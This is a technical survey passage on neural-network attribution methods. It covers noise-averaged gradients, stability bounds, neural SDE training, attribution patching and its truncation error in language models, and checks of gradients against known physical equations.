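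Averaging doesn't always make an attribution less faithful. For random noise ε, the infidelity of the scores φ is the average of (φ · ε − (f(x + ε) − f(x)))². Setting its derivative to zero gives the scores that minimize it, φ = E[ε · f(x + ε)]/σ², which is the gradient of F. With enough samples, no other set of scores better predicts the effect of this kind of noise. However, the result doesn't cover the removal of an object or a word, which is usually the change people want to know about.

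Some implementations average the absolute values of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For the rippled line, the absolute values average about 6.4 at large σ, because the positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. They also note that the signed average generally lacks completeness, meaning its scores don't add up to the output.

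If a network is sensitive to tiny changes in its input, SmoothGrad hides that sensitivity, which is a problem for someone investigating an adversarial attack. The *SmoothGrad* paper acknowledges that the noise in a gradient map may faithfully describe the network. In 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still called it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features or a limitation of the method.

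### Choosing the noise

In a ReLU network, noise that stays inside one linear region has no effect on the average. Goh and colleagues conclude that the noise must reach many regions without moving so far that the copies become irrelevant. Their method, SmoothTaylor, starts from the first-order Taylor approximation of f(x) around a nearby point z. It then averages the terms for each feature over random points z = x + ε:

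SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z)]

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images by replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches one after another with random pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the remaining output, so lower is better. These results are for a 121-layer network, with 100 samples for SmoothTaylor:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 23.63 |
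| Integrated gradients, average of 20 random baselines | 21.43 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.001 | 23.60 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.1 | 22.03 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5 | 21.25 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 2 | 23.54 |

Goh and colleagues attribute the poor result at small σ to shattered gradients that the average fails to smooth. Stein's lemma suggests another explanation, because it gives

SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = −σ² · ∂²F/∂xᵢ²

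With unlimited samples, SmoothTaylor measures curvature rather than slope, so it gives every feature of a linear function a score of zero. When the noise is small, the network is almost linear over the sampled range, and the scores are mostly sampling error. With 100 samples, that error is typically σ/10 times the gradient. A map of absolute scores can therefore partly reflect the size of the gradient, which may be why the method ranks patches fairly well.

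An adaptive version that chooses σ separately for each image lowered the score to 19.55. But it chooses σ by minimizing that same score, which accounts for some of the improvement. The numerical comparison also leaves out SmoothGrad.

Injected noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, where the network's behaviour may be irrelevant to real images. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this adds noise to the averaged map. An earlier version (2024) puts the share of this added noise at up to 12.6%.

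Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* that people usually take too few samples to approximate the average well. Their method splits the average Jacobian into parts and smooths only the nonlinearities, which makes it more than 100 times as fast.

With one hidden layer, we can compute the average gradient without sampling, because each ReLU's average slope is the probability that the unit is active. In the first section's worked example at (2, 1), with σ = 1, the two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.91, and averaging changes the gradient from (1, 4) to (0.94, 3.67).

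Blurring the finished map takes even less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared this with SmoothGrad in a test that places several images in a grid and checks whether the scores fall on the right one. Blurring did better in most cases. But the test only measures where the scores fall, and a blurred map is no longer the gradient of either f or F.

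### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how much an attribution changes when the training data change. They call this stability, although it concerns two different networks rather than two nearby inputs. They use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map rather than success in predicting interventions.

An upper bound on the instability provably falls as the noise's standard deviation σ grows, while an upper bound on the fidelity error rises in proportion to σ√m, where m is the number of input features. For smooth networks, a fidelity bound of this form follows from the curvature bound in the previous section, because the noise vector has a length of about σ√m. For a three-colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √m is about 388, so even noise with σ = 0.15 moves the image a distance of about 58.

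The experiments compared maps from pairs of networks on ImageNet, with σ at 15% of the pixel range and 100 samples. Structural similarity is 1 for identical maps. Overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in at least one map's top 500.

| Networks | Attribution | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
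| Two ResNet50s, separate training sets | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, separate training sets | Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap between the gradient maps of the two ResNet50s, but the maps still shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) likewise found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that changing only the randomness in training can give qualitatively different maps, even with SmoothGrad. Such differences aren't necessarily errors, since two networks may rely on different pixels.

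Smoothing trades exactness for stability. For the rippled line, it causes a large fidelity error by Ye and Farnia's definition but improves predictions of larger changes. As σ grows without limit, the averaged gradient of a bounded output shrinks to zero, so it becomes perfectly stable but uninformative.

### Averages of relevance maps

Averaging also works with LRP, though LRP scores are generally not derivatives, so the average has no simple interpretation as the gradient of a smoothed network. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* asks how many samples such an average needs. Let R be the width of the range in which a pixel's score can fall. The average of m scores is within t of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ if

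m ≥ R² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The error falls as 1/√m for both gradients and LRP. The bound on R for gradients contains the product of the layers' weight norms, whereas R for LRP's β-rule doesn't depend on the weights. This rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + β and negative ones by −β. When β = 0, R is 1, so 185 samples are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With β = 0, the scores of about 150,000 pixel values add up to at most 1, so an error of 0.1 would be much larger than nearly all of them. With β = 1 and ten layers, the bound on R doesn't depend on the weights, but at 786,432 it is too large to be useful in practice.

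The experiments show how much of LRP's advantage comes from scale. For 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers averaged two independent sets of maps and measured the distance between the averages. The table shows this distance for the squared gradient divided by the distance for LRP, with 50 noisy copies per set:

| Network | LRP rule | Original scale | Averages rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
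| ResNet-50 | β = 0 | 546 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 | 84.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | β = 0 | 17,325 | 4.1 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | β = 1 | 2,361 | 1.8 |

After rescaling, LRP still converges faster, but by a factor of about 1 to 4 rather than hundreds or thousands. The paper also uses the missing weight norms to explain why LRP maps change little when someone randomizes a network's weights. This insensitivity counts against LRP as an explanation method, because a map that hardly depends on the weights can converge quickly without describing the network.

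### Training with noise in every layer

Noise can also go into the network instead of the input. NoiseGrad, which Bykov, Hedström and colleagues proposed, averages attributions over noisy copies of the weights, so it explains a group of similar networks. Jha, Ewetz and colleagues (2021), in *On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, instead add noise during training. Of all the work on attributions, theirs applies dynamical-systems theory most directly. Each layer computes

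xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + gₖ(xₖ) + noise

They call these networks neural stochastic differential equations (neural SDEs), because a differential equation with a random term, solved in steps, has the same form as the networks. They call the noise-free versions neural ODEs, but these are ordinary residual networks, and the study does not test whether they follow a flow.

They trained both versions of three architectures on ImageNet, then switched the noise off and computed attributions for 100 correctly classified images, repeating the analysis five times. They divided max-sensitivity by the length of the original attribution so that shorter gradients alone would not lower the result. The table includes DeepLIFT, which compares activations with their values at a baseline, and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with several baselines.

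| Attribution for ResNet-50 | Ordinary network | Trained with noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.579 | 0.450 | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.750 | 0.613 | 18% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.357 | 0.323 | 9% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.595 | 0.551 | 7% |

If the attribution keeps its length, a fall from 0.579 to 0.450 means it turns by about 26° instead of 34°. For the plain gradient, the angle falls only from about 35° to 32°. In the other two architectures, sensitivity also fell for all four methods, by 3% to 19%.

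Jha and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain these results. They proved that the worst-case total change in attributions is smaller for a neural SDE, but this total is the sum of the signed changes, which by completeness equals the change in the output. Suppose two features have scores of 3 and −2, and a tiny change in the input swaps them. The scores still sum to 1, so the total change is zero, yet each score has changed by 5 and the ranking has reversed.

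The proof has another gap. It bounds the change in the ordinary network's output by e^(CT) times the change in the input, and the noisy network's by e^((C+N)T) times that change, where N is positive and depends on the noise. The noisy network has the larger bound, but comparing upper bounds doesn't show which network's output changes more. The proof concludes that the noisy network's output changes less by assuming that both networks are equally accurate on all data points. Equal accuracy wouldn't imply that conclusion, and Jha and colleagues themselves report that more noise lowers accuracy.

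The experiment still shows that networks trained with noise had steadier attributions in all 12 comparisons. It does not show why. A simple possibility is that the noise discourages curvature. If a layer's noise has a small standard deviation s, the average training loss is approximately

loss + (s²/2) · (sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the layer's state)

Training on noisy states therefore penalizes curvature in the loss, much like the Hessian penalties in the previous section. Testing this would require measuring the curvature of both networks at matched accuracy. Jha and colleagues give no accuracy figures and did not measure how sensitivity depends on the amount of noise.

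### Shaping the noise with attributions

Jha, Ewetz and colleagues (2022) follow up in *Shaping Noise for Robust Attributions in Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* by making the noise stronger for features that matter more. Training starts with the same noise everywhere. After each round, they compute the attributions, remove outliers, rescale the scores to between −1 and 1, and multiply the noise in the next round by these scores. Training takes about 39% longer than without noise.

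The theoretical argument treats the classifier as the solution of an equation with a diffusion term, which smooths the classifier the way heat flow evens out temperature. The two cited theorems limit how far the output changes and how large its gradient can be, but like the step-size condition, they don't limit how quickly the gradient changes direction.

These are the sensitivities for ResNet-50. "Noise tunnel" is a version of SmoothGrad, here averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image.

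| Attribution | No noise in training | Uniform noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.576 | 0.450 | 0.420 |
| Integrated gradients with noise tunnel | 1.036 | 0.983 | 0.866 |
| Saliency | 0.596 | 0.551 | 0.478 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.554 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

Averaging over noisy images made the attributions much less stable here, contrary to its purpose. In the other two architectures, the sensitivity with the noise tunnel was between 1.41 and 1.44, about what it would be for two unrelated maps of equal length, which differ by √2 (about 1.41) times that length. The likely cause is sampling error, because drawing new noise for every image and taking few samples produces a different map each time. Jha and colleagues don't report the number of samples. Using the same noise vectors for every image would remove this source of instability.

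They also tested faithfulness by gradually restoring the highest-ranked pixels in a blurred image and tracking the probability of the original class. A higher score means the probability recovers sooner.

| Network | Attribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.510 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.544 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients with noise tunnel | 0.590 |
| Trained with uniform noise | Integrated gradients | 0.652 |
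| Trained with shaped noise | Integrated gradients | 0.683 |

The first three rows compare attributions of the same network, so they are good evidence that averaging improved the ranking, even though it lowered stability. The last two rows are harder to interpret because a network trained with noise may recognize blurred images better, which would raise its score for any ranking of the pixels. A random ranking for each network would have provided a baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

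The follow-up also shows why cancellation between features matters in practice. The ordinary network's score reached 95% of its final value about a tenth of the way along the path from the baseline to the image, but its gradients stayed large. Since the score hardly changed after that, the later contributions must have nearly cancelled across the pixels, while still changing individual pixels' attributions. In the network with shaped noise, the later gradients were small and pointed in inconsistent directions, which may help explain why integrated gradients benefited from the noise.

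There is little independent evidence. *Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) applied the method to images of electrical signals from a building's wiring. Training with noise lowered test accuracy from 87.2% to 82.9%, though the network trained this way did better on most inputs with added noise. The study compared the attribution maps only by eye, so it supports the reported loss of accuracy but does not replicate the gain in stability.

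## Truncation error when gradients stand in for interventions

The bounds and smoothing methods described so far limit how much an attribution changes between inputs. In language models, researchers can also test an attribution's faithfulness directly by overwriting an internal component and measuring how the output changes.

### Patching by intervention and by gradient

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, then copies a component's activation from one run into the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small language model GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The measured output is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores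 a model gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. If copying one activation from the first run into the second shifts the output towards "Mary", that component carries information about who gave the bag.

Every component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. Let a be the activation in the run being patched, a + δ its value in the other run, and M the output as a function of this activation. The true effect Δ and its estimate Δ̂ are

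Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This method is input times gradient with the change δ in place of the input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers rediscovered the older method under a new name. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that the gradient method is 30,000 times as fast as patching every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) at every position. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for head outputs but poor for the first feed-forward block and for the residual stream, the state to which each layer adds its correction.

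### Integrated gradients as numerical integration

Let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the output when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way. Its slope is m′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, so attribution patching is a single forward Euler step of size 1:

m(1) ≈ m(0) + m′(0)

The truncation error is the part of the change that the first-order term of the Taylor series leaves out. If the Hessian's norm is at most B along the path, this error is at most B‖δ‖²/2, so the same bound on curvature limits both how fast an attribution can change and how unfaithful it can be.

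The total truncation error is the sum of the errors made at each step. A later step can't amplify an earlier error because the slope m′(t) depends on t but not on m, so step-size stability doesn't affect the total.

The true effect is the integral of m′(t) from 0 to 1, which integrated gradients approximates by averaging the slope at S points. The error falls as 1/S if the points are at the start of each interval, which amounts to taking S Euler steps, and as 1/S² if they are at the midpoints. As S grows, the result approaches the activation-patching effect.

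This holds only if the component moves alone. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, a variant that takes less compute. It interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, so all the activations move together. Suppose M = a₁a₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, but integrating along the joint path gives each a score of ½.

### Splitting the error

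Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into a quadratic term and a remainder:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ

Here H is the Hessian of M at the starting activation. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the path, the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Adding ½δᵀHδ to the estimate gives the Hessian-vector-product correction. Software can compute Hδ without forming H, as in the curvature penalties described earlier.

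Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score of 0.1 means the correction changes the estimate by 10%. At 1 or more, the correction can cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. The score equals the relative error if the remainder is zero.

When δ is large, a multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and corrects each one:

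Δ̂ₖ = Σⱼ [∇M(aⱼ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aⱼ)δ/(2K²)], with aⱼ = a + (j/K)δ for j = 0, …, K − 1

Each part has a remainder of at most L₃‖δ/K‖³/6, and there are K of them, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

A one-dimensional example is the weight that an attention head gives to one of two tokens, M(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the difference between their attention scores. Both patches in the table change a by 6.

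| | a from 6 to 0 | a from −2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.498 | 0.863 |
| Attribution patching | −0.015 | 0.630 |
| Reliability score | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| One correction | −0.059 | 2.069 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.488 | 0.884 |
| Integrated gradients, ten midpoints | −0.498 | 0.864 |

In the first case, the token starts with almost all of the attention, where the curve is flat, so the gradient estimate is only 3% of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important components because of such saturated attention. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the estimate is 1.5 and the true effect is 0.498. In the second case, one correction makes the estimate much worse because the curve bends upward at −2 but flattens after 0. The score flags both cases but doesn't show which estimate a single correction will improve.

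The last two rows of the table each take ten backward passes. For short steps, the midpoint rule's error is about one sixteenth of the multi-step correction's at the same number of passes. The 1/K² decrease in the multi-step correction's error therefore gives it no advantage over integrated gradients with well-placed points.

### Results on five model families

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides IOI, the tasks were completing a fact and choosing a year later than a given one ("greater-than"). Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

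| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
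| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error in name identification. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, much as in the second column of the sigmoid example. Five steps brought the error slightly below its starting level. Zhang and Wang attribute the overshoot to patches too large for a single Taylor expansion.

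Truncation error can't easily explain the results for facts. Five corrected steps and ten-point integrated gradients are different approximations of the same integral, and on Gemma-2-2B their errors differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Both seem to have converged to a value about 40% away from the measured effect. On Pythia-410M's name task, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35, although it should approach zero as points are added. A mismatch between the intervention used as the reference and the path that the gradients follow could cause an error that remains however many points are used, but Zhang and Wang do not investigate this possibility.

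The correction also worked for more natural changes to the prompt. When one landmark was swapped for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, one correction lowered the mean absolute error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M.

In GPT-2's name task, one attention head that detects repeated tokens had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the recommended threshold of 0.3, but the error was 3.4 times the original estimate.

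### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network's response to a patch rather than from the patched component itself. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

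However, this comparison leaves out a factor. If the neuron computes f(z) and the rest of the network computes G, the chain rule gives

M″ = G″ · (f′)² + G′ · f″

The local correction uses only f″ and omits the slope G′, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output. Because G′ differs in size and sign between neurons, the correlation could be near zero even if the activation function caused all of the curvature.

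Another result suggests that, for neurons, the activation function's curvature causes most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to the input of a neuron's activation function, but 4.3% for patches to its output. Both patches have the same true effect, because the input determines the output. The estimates differ only because the first also linearizes the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the two errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. The outputs of attention heads don't pass through such a function first, so for them the curvature must come from later in the network.

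Computing a local nonlinearity exactly can therefore help. To estimate the effect of changing the inputs to an attention calculation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, this greatly reduced the number of important attention components that attribution patching missed.

The AtP* paper also describes a failure that can occur even when the error in every part of the network is small. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If linearization overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true one. The paper's remedy is to repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

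The number of layers after the patch also matters, at least in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang's estimate of L₃, the rate at which the Hessian changes, fell from a median of 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. This fits the earlier derivation in which curvature builds up along a flow, since the effect of a patch in an early layer passes through more layers. Gemma-2-2B did not show this trend.

The choice of output can also add curvature. In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise measuring effects in logits, where most effects add up linearly, rather than in probabilities. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33.3% with raw logits and 40.9% with probabilities.

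### The reliability score as a detector

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score finds estimates with relative errors above 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between the score and the error was 0.48. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an estimate with an error above 50% has a higher score than a more accurate one, was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

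With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of those it flagged were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, while a high score is only a reason to check it.

The score doesn't help much in deciding which flagged components to check first. If the ranking within the flagged and unflagged groups were random, the threshold alone would give an AUC of about 0.79. The reported AUC is 0.70, so the ranking within the groups was worse than random, unless the figures come from different samples.

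The AUC was above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the true effect and left out the lowest quarter. Excluding tiny effects is sensible, because a large relative error in a negligible effect hardly matters. But sorting by true effect requires activation patching, which makes the score unnecessary. Researchers can sort by patch size in advance, but they would then need a suitable threshold within each group.

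### The cost of a correction

Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only those with high scores. On GPT-2's name task, they report that this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the estimate, so computing the score already requires computing a single correction. Correcting only some components can therefore save computation only on further steps.

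An approximation to activation patching saves time only if many components share the same passes. Integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass per component at each point, while exact patching takes one forward run per component. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, integrated gradients with ten points would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, compared with 1,024 forward runs for exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor and call it infeasible.

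They describe such a shortcut for the correction, which computes Hδ once for all components and splits the result among them. However, component i then receives

½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The second term comes from interactions with other components, which don't occur when component i is patched alone. In the example M = a₁a₂, the shortcut gives each activation a correction of ½, although patching either one alone has no effect. Zhang and Wang raise the same objection to integrating along a joint path.

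The interactions can be large. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured them for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B. A typical head's combined interactions were 5.8 times its own curvature in a set of 32 heads, and 77 times in the full set of 1,152.

The same paper times the methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The corrections covered only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

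| Method | Seconds per layer, IOI | Relative error, IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.29 | 1.47% |
| One correction | 18.69 | 1.32% |
| Five steps | 169.23 | 1.31% |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 147.10 | 1.31% |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 2.61 | 1.29% |
| Guided-AP | 2.69 | 0.95% |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 125.24 | 0% |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Even a single correction took about eight times as long per neuron as exact patching on this task, and 15 to 19 times as long on the other two. The multi-step correction helps explain where attribution patching goes wrong, but its running time makes it hard to recommend as a replacement for exact patching.

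Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose instead, uses the exact measurements to learn what the errors have in common:

1. Patch 64 neurons exactly, chosen across the whole range of estimates.
2. Take the median of their errors and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
3. Use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

On Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than spending the same time on exact patching of the largest estimates alone.

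### Relevance patching

Another approach replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the change δ by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

- **Normalization:** the number by which a layer divides its input is held fixed.
- **Activation functions:** the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the derivative.
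- **Products of two signals:** each signal receives half of the relevance.

They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-identification prompts. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
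| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in every case except GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, and it takes no more passes. In most models, the gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and smallest for attention outputs. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlations were still only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so even a value near 1 doesn't show that the estimated effects have the right size.

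RelP has also done well at selecting groups of components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to choose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They then set all the other neurons to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour. RelP beat ten-point integrated gradients in almost every setting with a tenth of the backward passes.

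Part of that advantage may come from how they placed the ten points. Their formula uses the end of each interval, so its error falls only as 1/S. In the example where a goes from −2 to 4, the true effect is 0.863. Ten endpoints give 0.834, and ten midpoints give 0.864.

### Noise or systematic error

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues motivate RelP by saying that gradients in large networks are noisy, citing Balduzzi and colleagues' work on shattered gradients. RelP's success doesn't establish that the gradients are noisy, because its rules also reduce truncation error.

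The rule for activation functions is an example. If f(0) = 0, as it is for the smooth activations in these models, then

f(a)/a = ∫₀¹ f′(ta) dt

The ratio is the average slope between 0 and a, so RelP in effect applies integrated gradients to each unit separately, with a baseline of zero. This gives the exact change in a unit's output when its input is set to zero, but not when the input is set to its value for another prompt.

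Normalization is an even simpler case. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length and the output is the first component of the result. At (1, 0), the output is 1 and its gradient is zero in both directions. Replacing the vector with (0, 1) lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts no change. Holding the length fixed when taking the gradient gives the correct answer, −1. The gradient is exact and changes smoothly nearby, so noise does not cause the error. Nanda cites normalization as one reason attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, where patches are large.

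The results for GPT-2 Small are also evidence against noise as the main cause. Attention and feed-forward blocks both add their outputs to the residual stream, so their gradients come from the same backward pass through nearly the same layers. If those gradients were mostly noise, both sets of estimates should be poor, but the correlations were 0.979 for attention and 0.195 for feed-forward blocks. Nanda's results suggest that the first feed-forward block is a likely source of the error. It acts as an extension of the token embedding, and its output can change a lot when one name replaces another.

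Integrated gradients uses the network's own gradients, so where it agrees with RelP, those gradients must contain the needed information. On a grammatical task in Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that RelP and eight-point integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Averaging along a path could also cancel noise, so this agreement alone doesn't distinguish truncation error from noise.

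Zhang and Wang's single correction is a better test because it involves no averaging. Across attention heads in four models, it lowered the relative error by 72% to 90% using only derivatives at the starting activation. Those derivatives could not predict the effect of the whole patch if the gradient fluctuated like white noise between the starting and patched activations. The overshoot on Pythia-410M's name task shows that the gradient doesn't always change so predictably.

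Zhang and colleagues' later measurements also suggest that the errors are not independent. In 43% to 51% of cases on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign, which would be extremely unlikely if thousands of errors were independent. The errors also recurred from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, using each head's errors on earlier prompts to correct its average estimate reduced the error of that average by 75% to 79% in two models. But the same correction increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, possibly because the earlier measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head's estimate was large.

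None of these experiments rules out noisy gradients in the models where attribution patching did worst, such as GPT-2 Large. To check, researchers could add small random changes to the starting activation and recompute the estimates. Noisy gradients would scatter the estimates around the true effect, while truncation error would leave them close together but wrong.

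## Gradients checked against known equations

Activation patching can show whether a gradient predicts a network's response to a change, but not whether the network responds in the right way. Most networks have no independent standard for the right response. A network that imitates a physical system with known equations is an exception, because researchers can differentiate the equations too and compare the results with the network's gradients.

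### The tangent-linear reference

Suppose a system follows dx/dt = F(x), and a network forecasts its state a fixed time T ahead. Solving J′ = AJ along the trajectory, as in the analysis of curvature but with A now the Jacobian of the known F, gives J(T), the exact derivative of the final state with respect to the initial one. If the network has learned the dynamics, its Jacobian should be close to J(T). Meteorologists call J(T) the tangent-linear model and its transpose, the counterpart of backpropagation, the adjoint model. They use adjoint models mainly for sensitivity analysis, according to *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, a 1997 introduction.

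Comparing gradients with known equations can expose errors that no stability score detects. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are equal throughout the training data, and the system's next value is x₁. A network that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ forecasts every training example perfectly. Its gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so its curvature and max-sensitivity are zero. The gradient also exactly predicts the effect of changing the network's inputs. But in the real system x₂ has no effect, so the correct gradient is (1, 0).

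A gradient can therefore fail in two ways. It can misdescribe the network, for example because of a programming mistake or because the change is too large for a linear approximation. Or it can correctly describe a network that has learned the wrong sensitivities. Stability theory can help with the first failure at most, because its quantities depend only on the network and not on the system the network was meant to imitate.

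A finite-difference check tests for the first failure. It perturbs the input x in a direction p and compares the network's actual response with the response that its Jacobian N′ predicts:

Ψ(α) = ‖N(x + αp) − N(x)‖ / ‖α · N′(x)p‖

As α shrinks, this ratio should approach 1. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, ran this check on GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather. The ratio compares only the sizes of the two responses, so they also compared the values at individual grid points, which nearly matched. They then used the identity (N′p) · λ = p · (N′ᵀλ) to check that the adjoint was the transpose of the linearized network, and the two sides agreed to 15 digits. Any matrix satisfies this identity with its own transpose, so this last check would not catch a wrong Jacobian.

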